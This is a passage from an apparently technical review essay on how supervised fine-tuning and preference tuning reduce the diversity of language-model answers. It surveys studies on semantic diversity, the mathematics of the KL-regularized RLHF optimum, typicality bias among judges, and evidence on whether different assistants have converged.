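Deliberately changing the training data gives better evidence of the data's role than comparing two existing mixtures. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write summaries, then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts at a temperature of 1.0. After SFT on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, semantic diversity was 0.46. Adding DPO on human preferences cut it to 0.24. This is consistent with DPO removing the most diversity when SFT leaves plenty of it.

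The researchers then replaced the human data with synthetic data. They paired a larger model's summaries of news articles with the original human summaries, and labelled the model's as preferred and the human ones as rejected. Training on this data with DPO and two related methods left semantic diversity of only 0.07 to 0.08, while PPO and a similar reinforcement learning method, GRPO, kept 0.22 and 0.25. The synthetic data also changed the subject from Reddit posts to news, so the larger model's style may not explain all of the drop.

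However, the summaries suggest that style accounted for much of it. After DPO on the synthetic data, the model began its summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football with the same three words, "The article discusses". About 10% of its summaries followed a fixed frame of such phrases, close to the larger model's own rate of 10.5%. The rate was about 0.2% in human summaries and in those of models trained on the Reddit data. A judge model still preferred the synthetic-data summaries by a wide margin, because each one was fluent and well organised when read alone.

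It is hard to attribute the loss of diversity in these studies to one stage. SFT usually removes the most when the comparison starts from a base model, especially if a few other models wrote the SFT examples. Preference tuning can still halve the variety of answers from a model whose SFT data came from many people, and Kirk and colleagues also found a loss when they compared PPO with SFT. All these results come from fairly small open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The developers of the largest commercial assistants don't release the intermediate versions needed for a similar test.

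### Does tuning only remove bad answers?

Losing some of this diversity may harm no one, as when a model stops giving wrong answers to 12 times 12. Karouzos and colleagues cite *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) for the view that the fall in diversity is just quality control.

One way to test this is to count only acceptable answers. Shypula and colleagues call the result effective semantic diversity. In its simplest form, it is the number of different acceptable answers divided by the total number of answers.

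Suppose a base model responds to 16 requests for a coffee joke with six different jokes and ten pieces of irrelevant text. An assistant responds with 16 jokes, but only eight are different. Effective diversity rises from 6/16 to 8/16, but the share of jokes that are different falls from 100% to 50%. The assistant supplies more different jokes in total, but someone who asks it for another joke is more likely to get the same one again.

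Shypula and colleagues tested this on programs, since a computer can check both whether a program works and what it does. They took 108 programming problems and removed the goal from each, leaving only a description of the input, so a program could do anything with that input. They counted a program as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result. They counted two valid programs as the same if they gave identical results on all the inputs, even if their code differed.

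Researchers drew 32 programs per problem from several versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with up to 70 billion parameters. Preference-tuned models were 2.29 standard deviations less diverse than base models by the usual embedding measure, but 1.29 standard deviations more diverse by effective diversity. They also had higher effective diversity than SFT models.

When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the result reversed again, and the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models did. As in the coffee example, the preference-tuned models still produced more different programs in total, because they wrote so many more working ones.

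The main results use a version of the measure that compares programs in pairs. Shypula and colleagues count a working program and a broken one as different, so if half of a model's 32 programs failed and the other half all did the same thing, 52% of the pairs would count as different. Some of the measured rise over base models could therefore come from pairs of working and broken programs rather than from more variety among the working ones.

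They also tested 100 story prompts, where no program can decide what is acceptable. A judge model gave each story a quality score between 0 and 1 and estimated how similar pairs of stories were. The score for a pair was

quality of story A × quality of story B × (1 − similarity)

On this measure too, preference-tuned models scored higher than base and SFT models. But the formula counts quality twice. In an invented example, two base-model stories with a quality of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.1 would score 0.144. Two assistant stories with a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.6 would score 0.256, despite being much more alike. That weighting may suit a reader who mostly wants a decent story, but it might not suit a teacher who receives thirty stories from thirty pupils.

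Karouzos and colleagues asked how much of the loss of diversity remains among correct answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured the semantic diversity of all 16 answers and then of the correct ones alone. If tuning only removed errors, the diversity of the correct answers would hardly change.

IFEval tests instruction-following with requests that include demands a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. From the base model to the finished Think model, diversity on IFEval fell from 0.349 to 0.196 among all answers and from 0.333 to 0.187 among those that met the demands. The two falls are nearly the same size, so removing failures explains very little of the loss. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, removing failures explains most of the loss. For the Instruct model, diversity fell from 0.411 to 0.093 among all programs, but only from 0.123 to 0.091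 among correct ones.

Karouzos and colleagues report how much of the overall fall persists among correct answers, but their own published averages imply different figures for some tasks:

| Task | Share of the loss that persists, as reported | Share implied by the published averages |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 83% | 91–95% |
| Three mathematics tasks | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62–65% |
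| HumanEval (programs) | under 10% | about 10% |

The difference may come from how the researchers averaged over prompts. Either way, the order of the tasks is the same. By the reported figures, quality control explains most of the loss only on the two programming tasks, and by the other figures, only on HumanEval.

Even the HumanEval result is shaky, because the base model wrote few correct programs. The paper gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another, and reports that it solved only 14% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Measuring diversity requires at least two correct answers to the same problem, so the base model's diversity figure comes from few problems, presumably the easier ones.

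On school mathematics, the base model solved 95% of the problems at least once in 16 tries but only 56% at the first attempt. For these problems, tuning mostly made the model reliable at something it could already do, and the loss of wrong answers was a clear gain. It also lost some variety among correct solutions, though this matters less to someone who only wants the answer. (The narrowing can still reduce the benefit of taking a majority vote over several attempts.)

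The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Shypula and colleagues count how many different acceptable answers a model produces in a fixed number of attempts, and this count can rise after tuning because many more attempts succeed. Karouzos and colleagues measure how much the successful answers differ from one another, and this falls. Both studies generally find less variety after tuning among programs that pass the check, which is the one comparison they share. They also agree that stories become more alike when quality is ignored.

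Of the checkable tasks, IFEval is the most like everyday requests, and it gives the least support to the quality-control explanation. But some of the base model's varied answers may have followed instructions, such as a word count, and still been dull, confused or irrelevant, so the share of worthwhile variety lost is probably below 83%. The judge model also rated the finished assistants' stories above the base model's about 97% of the time, which suggests that many of the stories that disappeared were bad.

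It is harder to judge the loss of diversity when the request is for a coffee joke. An assistant that always tells the same passable joke is better than the base model in one way, because it no longer responds with forum complaints or requests for tea jokes. To find out how many good jokes it has also stopped telling, researchers would need to rate the base model's jokes individually and measure the variety among the good ones before and after each tuning stage.

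## Why optimizing a reward narrows answers

Preference tuning has a precise mathematical goal, so we can calculate how a perfectly trained assistant would answer a request for a coffee joke. In this calculation, variety can disappear even when judges barely prefer one joke to another. The calculation doesn't apply to SFT, which works differently and removed most of the variety in the Olmo models.

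### The objective and its optimum

RLHF trains an assistant to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting model, usually the SFT model. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) the tuned model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give the objective as

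maximize E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(y)] is the average reward of the tuned model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model has moved:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. The weight β sets the cost of moving. The best possible tuned model is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

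where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z, and substitute that into the objective. The π₀ terms cancel, leaving

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Training can't change β ln Z, and the KL term is smallest, at zero, when π equals π\*.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to tell the mugging joke and the decaf joke, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. At the optimum, the odds of the mugging joke over the decaf joke are exp(0.1/β) to 1, so a small difference in reward can produce a large difference in probability when β is small. At β = 0.05 the odds are about 7.4 to 1, and the assistant tells the mugging joke 88% of the time. At β = 0.02 they are about 148 to 1, and it tells the mugging joke about 99% of the time.

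Only the ratio of reward to β matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without knowing the scale of the rewards. The notation can also be confusing, because some papers use β for the inverse. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), for example, writes the exponential as exp(βr), so a larger β means a weaker penalty.

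### How a slight preference becomes a near-certainty

Reward models usually get their scale from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that judges prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A reward gap of 0.1 therefore means judges prefer the mugging joke 52.5% of the time. That is almost an even split, yet at β = 0.02 the assistant would tell the other joke less than once in a hundred requests.

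Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the result in terms of preferences. If a share p of judges prefer one of two answers, that answer's probability after tuning is proportional to π₀ × p^(1/β). They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises p to a power between 10 and 100. With an 80/20 split and β = 0.1, two answers that started out equally likely end up at 99.9999% and 0.0001%. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms. Most people don't care which one a sentence contains, but the optimal model would use the same one nearly every time.

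Other slight preferences grow in the same way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a small bias towards longer answers in preference data.

Magnifying the majority view can improve answers when the minority has made a mistake. Slocum and colleagues used a dataset in which judges disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and they note that much of this disagreement is probably random error. If one judge in five misreads a multiplication, an assistant that sides with the other four is better than one that gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. But when judges disagree about jokes, the minority isn't wrong, and siding with the majority removes a joke that a fifth of people would have preferred.

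### Does the penalty protect variety?

Rafailov and colleagues say the KL penalty maintains diversity and keeps the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. The 2023 forum reply defending RLHF made a similar argument. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The exponential is never zero, so any answer the starting model could give remains possible.

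The proof is correct but offers little protection. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two equally likely answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The worse answer remains possible, but no user will ever see it. This calculation comes from GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), who argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that researchers have misidentified the cause of narrow answers. With common settings, the best solution to the training problem is a model that gives one kind of answer, so unlimited computing power, high-quality data and perfect optimization would only bring the assistant closer to it.

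Slocum and colleagues say the penalty causes the loss of diversity, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to the goal of maximizing average reward and holds that the penalty only counteracts it. The second account seems more accurate, since without any penalty the optimum would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answers. But Slocum and colleagues are right that β controls two effects, because the penalty combines a bonus for spreading probability over many answers with a deduction for answers that were unlikely under the starting model. A developer who raises β to keep more variety must therefore also keep more of the starting model's habits, including bad ones.

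They therefore give the two parts separate weights, α for the bonus and β for the penalty. With α = 1, the 80/20 split among judges would produce roughly an 80/20 split among answers. In practice, quality fell when α was large, so they recommend an intermediate value. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral assistant on the same preference data with DPO and with their own method. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. Sampling at a temperature of 1.4 produced other names but also strings of nonsense. Their method gave comparable variety and degraded the text much less.

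### When the rewards are equal

The objective narrows the choice among good answers only when their rewards differ. If two answers earn exactly the same reward, the exponentials cancel and the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the starting model produces the mugging joke 30% of the time, the decaf joke 10%, and forum complaints or requests for tea jokes the other 60%. If both jokes score 1 and everything else scores far lower, the optimum is 75% mugging and 25% decaf. The other answers disappear, but the jokes keep their three-to-one ratio.

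GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case of equal rewards by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to give a random number, either 1 or 2. A program gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with several values of β and random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs produced a model that gave only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

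This is more collapse than the formula predicts. With equal rewards, the optimum should preserve the starting ratio, so it can't explain why some runs reversed it and settled on 2. The path of training must also matter. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on its own answers, so a number that happens to come up more often early on is reinforced more and becomes even more common. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a LessWrong post, had earlier proposed that the rule for updating the model contributes to collapse, and the results for 1 and 2 fit that idea.

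### Changing the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the reward that would make all good answers equally likely in the optimum. They call it Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), and it works on each batch of answers during training:

1. Choose a threshold, and count every answer that scores at or above it as good.
2. Among the good answers, find the one that the starting model considers most likely, and call it z.
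3. Replace the reward of each good answer y with r(z) + β(ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y)), and leave the other rewards alone.

If the starting model tells the mugging joke ten times as often as the decaf joke, and β is 0.05, the decaf joke receives a reward bonus of 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.115. The exponential converts this bonus into a tenfold increase in the decaf joke's odds, which cancels the mugging joke's initial advantage. The bonus is small because the objective is so sensitive to small differences in reward.

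GRPO and RLOO are ordinary reinforcement learning methods, and MARA modifies RLOO's rewards. In many MARA runs on the test with 1 and 2, the model learned to give both numbers about equally often while still using the correct format. The results were less clear for chat, where GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests from WildChat, with a reward model as the judge, and tested it on a separate set of creative questions.

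| Model | Lexical diversity (EAD) | Semantic diversity | Functionally distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA increased variety of wording but did not restore semantic diversity. The number of distinct answers rose, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the increase with the forward penalty is large enough to take seriously. The ordinary methods reduced semantic diversity by only about an eighth here, far less than SFT did in the Olmo models. Both MARA models scored higher than the ordinary ones on a second reward model not used in training, so the extra variety did not lower measured quality.

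The forward penalty reverses the KL term, averaging over the starting model's answers instead of the tuned model's. Many researchers expect it to preserve more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, and argue that coverage depends mainly on β and on the sizes of the rewards and starting probabilities. They derive its optimum as β π₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Applied to two equally likely jokes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the two formulas give the weaker joke these shares:

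| β | Usual penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 19% |
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 9% |
| 0.001 | effectively 0% | 0.5% |

A small β narrows the answers under either penalty, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue, but the type of penalty makes a considerable difference at β = 0.02. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li et al. (2026) call the choice of penalty a neglected key to preserving diversity in RLVR. But correct answers in RLVR usually earn equal rewards, and both formulas then keep the starting ratio between them. Any benefit there would have to come from the course of training rather than from a better optimum.

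### Judges who prefer the familiar

The objective magnifies the preferences the judges express, but it doesn't determine which joke they like better. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that judges have a typicality bias, meaning they tend to choose the more conventional answer. The paper connects this bias with findings in psychology that people like things they have seen before and trust text that is easy to process. When several answers are equally good, as several coffee jokes might be, judges favor the more familiar one.

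To model the bias, they use a base model's probability for an answer as a measure of how typical it is, and add its logarithm to the reward:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π₀(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real merit and α is the strength of the bias. (This α has nothing to do with the weight of the same name in the work of Slocum and colleagues.) Substituting this reward into the optimum gives exp(α ln π₀(y)/β), which equals π₀(y)^(α/β). That combines with the π₀(y) already there, so

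π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

For answers of equal merit, tuning raises the starting probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1. Suppose three jokes start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 3, as it is when α = 0.1 and β = 0.05. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. A temperature of 1/3 would have the same effect if it applied to whole jokes instead of one token at a time.

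To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, people tended to rate as more helpful the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base to measure typicality and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

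They also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and measured how often the preferred answer was the more likely one. Across five base models, the rate ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where 50% would mean no bias.

These results show that judges' preferences and base-model probabilities are correlated, but they don't show that judges like familiarity for its own sake. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and a base model may assign the clearer one a higher probability. The results for the four extra datasets aren't adjusted even for correctness. The rate was lowest, between 51.6% and 56.4%, for summaries judged by people, and higher, between 57.5% and 60.2%, for a dataset judged by GPT-4, so human psychology is an incomplete explanation. *One Bias After Another* (2026) raises the related possibility that reward models favour the recognisable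 styles of language models that appear often in their training data.

The size of the effect is harder to judge than its existence. Zhang and colleagues estimated α = 0.57 from the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so α has to be divided by the number of tokens. If every joke is 15 tokens long, α becomes 0.038. At β = 0.05, the exponent γ is then about 1.8, and the three jokes get roughly 62%, 25% and 12% of the probability. Without this correction, γ would be 12.4 and the most likely joke would get 99.8%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.01, the corrected exponent is 4.8 and the top joke gets 91%. For 100-token answers at β = 0.05, the exponent is just 1.1. On these figures, typicality bias could matter a lot for a one-line joke under a weak penalty, but much less for a long answer.

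### Narrowing by imitation

SFT raises the probability of the example answers and has no reward to magnify. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains that this is the same as minimizing a forward KL divergence from the examples to the model. The best possible result is a model that gives each answer as often as it appears in the examples. If 95 of 100 example replies to the coffee prompt are the mugging joke, a model that matches the examples perfectly tells it 95% of the time.

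Most training sets have only one example answer for a given prompt. Dierking and colleagues point out that a model free to fit every prompt separately would give that answer with probability 1. Real models don't go that far, because they share what they learn across prompts and usually see each example only a few times, but they do pick up whatever the examples have in common. Karouzos and colleagues explain the early loss in Olmo's Think line this way, as an accurate fit to a narrow target.

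Dierking and colleagues showed that imitation can narrow answers quickly. They trained three models on everyday decisions in which people from different cultures might reasonably choose differently, always using the answer from one side, such as the individualist one. With SFT, the models chose that side on nearly every new question well before they had seen all the training examples once. They did so even on questions about work and family, which the training had left out.

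SFT can also widen a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT has no inherent bias towards collapse, and that fine-tuned models can end up more or less varied than the data, depending on the model and dataset. Fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity to bring it closer to that of the data. This agrees with the partial recovery in Olmo's Instruct line.

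SFT doesn't optimize a reward, but it can pass on the effects of an earlier one, because the models that write its examples have often had preference tuning. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that a student model can inherit its teacher's loss of diversity. Text-davinci-002, the model that tended to answer 97, may also have inherited such effects, since people's ratings had shaped its examples. GX-Chen and colleagues note that imitating only high-scoring answers approximates the same kind of reward-weighted optimum that reinforcement learning pursues. So when a model loses variety during SFT, preferences may still have contributed.

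### Why DPO removes less from a narrow model

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model, but it gets there through pairs of answers. Rafailov and colleagues define the implied reward of an answer as r̂(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), which is positive if tuning has made the answer more likely. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, each training step moves the model in the direction

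β × σ(r̂(l) − r̂(w)) × [∇ ln π(w) − ∇ ln π(l)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the model's parameters that would raise a quantity fastest, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns the reward difference into a weight between 0 and 1. The bracketed term raises the probability of w relative to l. At the start of training both implied rewards are zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once the model has learned a preference and r̂(w) exceeds r̂(l) by 2, the weight drops to 0.12. If r̂(l) exceeds r̂(w) by 2 instead, the weight is 0.88.

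The formula only partly supports Karouzos and colleagues' explanation of why DPO has little effect on collapsed models. They say the training signal is proportional to the gap in implied reward between the two answers, but the weight is largest when the model ranks a pair wrongly and shrinks as the model favors the preferred answer more strongly. A version of their argument still works, because the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel when the two answers are nearly identical. But developers can also train a narrow model on answers from other models, and those answers may differ a great deal.

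A simpler explanation doesn't depend on the pairs being similar. At the optimum, a given reward gap multiplies the odds between two answers by the same factor, whatever their starting probabilities. Suppose the factor is ten. Two jokes that start at 50% each end up at 91% and 9%, and the chance that two users get different jokes falls from 50% to 17%. If SFT has already brought the jokes to 99% and 1%, DPO takes them to 99.9% and 0.1%, and that chance falls from 2% to 0.2%. DPO removes less variety in the second case because there was almost none left after SFT.

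### Which evidence supports which explanation

The timing of the loss suggests that imitation is the largest single cause, at least when the loss is measured from a base model. In Zhang and colleagues' own test of Tülu 3 70B, the semantic diversity of poems fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after SFT and to 10.8% after DPO. More than two thirds of the total drop therefore came before the model had trained on any preference comparisons. Typicality bias could have contributed to that part of the drop only indirectly, by shaping the example answers used in SFT.

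The best evidence for magnification comes from experiments in which Dierking and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty while keeping the data the same. With both RLHF and DPO, the side they trained for became more dominant as they weakened the penalty. Training for more steps had a similar effect, as expected if models move gradually towards a narrow optimum. Imitation alone can't explain either result. Magnification also fits the experiment in which DPO on human preferences halved the diversity of a model whose SFT data came from many Reddit users.

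The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues note that Olmo's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so the optimum should have been extremely narrow. But a program that only passes or fails answers gives many of them the same reward, and without a penalty the objective doesn't favor any of them over the others. *Lecture 10* adds that a model trained on its own answers tends to stay close to where it started, even without a penalty. The type of reward mattered too. Models that Olmo's developers rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base diversity on average, and those they rewarded for working code kept 88%.

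Typicality bias predicts more specifically that, among equally good answers, the tuned model will favour the one the starting model gave most often. The runs that settled on 1 fit this prediction, but a program assigned the rewards in that experiment without favouring familiar answers, so the pattern can arise without biased judges. The preference for 97 in text-davinci-002 doesn't fit, since the base model leaned towards 42, but that model was tuned only by SFT, which makes it a poor test of a theory about preference tuning. A better test would tune two copies of one model on the same prompts, one with ordinary preference pairs and the other with pairs chosen so that the familiar answer wins only half the time. If the second copy told a much wider variety of coffee jokes of the same quality, judges' preference for familiar answers would be an important cause of the narrowing.

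## Whether different assistants have come to sound alike

People who complain that AI assistants all sound the same may mean that each assistant repeats itself or that different assistants give the same answer. Most evidence on tuning concerns repetition by a single model. A user can get around that by trying another assistant, but not if ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all tell the same mugging joke.

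### The "Artificial Hivemind"

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that assistants give the same answers. The researchers first built Infinity-Chat, a collection of real requests with many acceptable answers, by having GPT-4o sort 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4 through WildChat. This produced 26,070 open-ended requests and 8,817 closed ones. Many of the open-ended requests are very ordinary. Qiu and colleagues list examples such as "Show me a joke?" and "Give me Teacher's Day gift ideas".

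Jiang and colleagues gave 100 of these requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used a temperature of 1.0 and a setting called top-p, which limited each draw to the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. They then compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

- For answers from the same model, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, where a case is one model answering one request.
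- For answers from different models to the same request, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81.
- For answers to different requests, it was between 0.1 and 0.2.

Some answers shared exact phrases. When asked to describe a range of slim phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, but Alibaba makes both, so the match is weak evidence that different developers' models sound alike.

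For each request, Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers out of all 1,250 and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model gave its own distinctive answer, all 50 could come from one model. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

### How similar would different ideas be?

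The 0.1 similarity between answers to different requests is too low a baseline for judging a similarity of 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that answers to different requests have no topic in common, so any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more alike. They instead measured the similarity of pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.72 when a clustering algorithm decided which ideas were different and 0.70 when a language model did. Jiang and colleagues' lowest averages for different models are therefore about the same as the similarity between two answers with different ideas.

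Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61.2% in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this gap as a real effect. But the 61.2% comes from comparing answers from the same model, so the remaining evidence mainly shows that models repeat themselves.

The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. If the 50 most similar answers had been drawn at random from the whole pool, they would have come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 writers who thought differently.

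Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them and the weaver in 13.6%. Some answers offered several metaphors. In answers from 43 of the models in the original study, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The description of two groups was therefore wrong, but it also understated how much the models agreed on this request.

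Time, however, was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. This is still a lot of agreement among 15 models from three developers. The 48% figure is probably the best single measure of how often assistants settle on the same idea, because it doesn't depend on embeddings.

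People might agree with each other nearly as often as assistants do. The comparison of time to a river goes back to Heraclitus, so a model that uses it may only reflect what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### Similar content, different manner

Embeddings hardly capture layout or tone, as the human ratings of similarity showed, so comparing them can't show whether assistants *sound* alike. Qiu and colleagues removed any instructions about style or format from 279 Infinity-Chat requests, then measured 25 features of the answers from 18 models. Fifteen of the models came from five open-weight families: Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite. The other three were lightweight versions of DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT.

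The normalized similarity score, *N*, is 1 when different models' answers to the same request differ no more than repeated answers from one model, and 0 when they differ as much as pairs picked at random from all requests and models. For yes-or-no features, such as whether an answer has headers, the distance is the share of pairs in which only one answer has the feature.

| Feature | Same model | Different models | Random pair | *N* |
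|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence content | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Lists | 7% | 16% | 37% | 0.700 |
| Length (characters) | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Headers | 8% | 40% | 51% | 0.242 |
| Stock opening | 7% | 32% | 36% | 0.115 |
| Stock closing | 10% | 30% | 33% | 0.101 |

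A stock opening is a remark such as "Sure!" or "That's a great question". In pairs of answers from the same model, only one answer has a stock opening 7% of the time, compared with 32% for pairs from different models. These figures don't count differences in which remark is used, so the real differences may be larger. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words.

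The contrast between 0.905 and 0.115 exaggerates the point, though. Random pairs usually answer different requests, which made Jiang and colleagues' baseline too easy and partly explains why *N* is high for embeddings. Stock openings depend much less on the request. If they didn't depend on it at all, a random pair would differ about as often as two models answering the same request, and *N* would be close to 0 however much the models differed. Qiu and colleagues recognise this problem and use *N* only to rank the features.

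Switching models raises the embedding distance by 74% and makes a mismatch in openings almost five times as common. Models therefore differ in content, but much more in manner. Someone who uses two assistants regularly could probably tell them apart by the openings, length and use of headers in their answers, even if both suggested the same Teacher's Day gift.

### Are they becoming more alike?

Two studies give different answers. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 by 12 developers. Each model answered 100 Infinity-Chat requests and listed unusual uses for ten objects, such as a shoe or a hammer. The researchers sorted the models into nine groups by release date and measured the embedding distance between models from different families within each group. This distance fell from about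 0.34 in the earliest group to just above 0.32 in the latest on Infinity-Chat, and from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for the unusual uses. The downward trend appeared in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, each with a different random choice of model from each family.

Patel and colleagues had only one answer per model to each request, so they couldn't measure how much each model repeated itself. This matters because more repetition within each model can also lower the distance between models. If two models' answers vary less but their typical answers stay the same, the two models' answers will still be closer to each other on average.

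Qiu and colleagues measured both distances, using one model from each of their five families for each year from 2024 to 2026. The distance within models changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of those, so outputs from the same model became more alike on those 17. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of those, so different models became less alike on those 14.

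The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, which agrees with Patel and colleagues. But the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%, so the models may have stayed closer to the same subject while differing more in the points they made about it. In style, the models became much more alike in whether they used lists (the distance fell by 39.8%), but less alike in length (up 31.5%) and far less alike in stock closings (up 169%).

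These trends come from only five models a year, and the significance tests account for the choice of requests but not the choice of models. Each model is in four of the ten possible pairs, so one developer's decision to stop ending answers with "I hope this helps" could cause much of a change. The models also differ from year to year in size and design. Patel and colleagues used a much broader sample but measured only embeddings. Together, the two studies give good evidence that embedding distances are shrinking and weaker evidence that manner is diverging.

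### What each training stage contributes

Qiu and colleagues also compared two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of post-training. Many of the models' distinctive habits, such as how often they used headers and stock openings, became pronounced during SFT. Preference tuning then made their content more similar. The embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, and they also became more similar on the sentence-level and word-overlap measures. Their style changed less consistently. By the end of RLVR, the two models differed more in headers, openings and closings than they had after SFT, but less in how densely they used lists.

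The drop from 0.252 to 0.172 is the most direct evidence that preference tuning makes different models' answers more alike. Some of the drop may come from each model's own answers becoming more repetitive, as with the trends over time. The Allen Institute for AI made both models and may have trained them on similar preference data, so models from rival companies might converge less. The base models could answer reliably only with three worked examples in the prompt, so the comparison can't show whether SFT had already made the content of the answers more alike.

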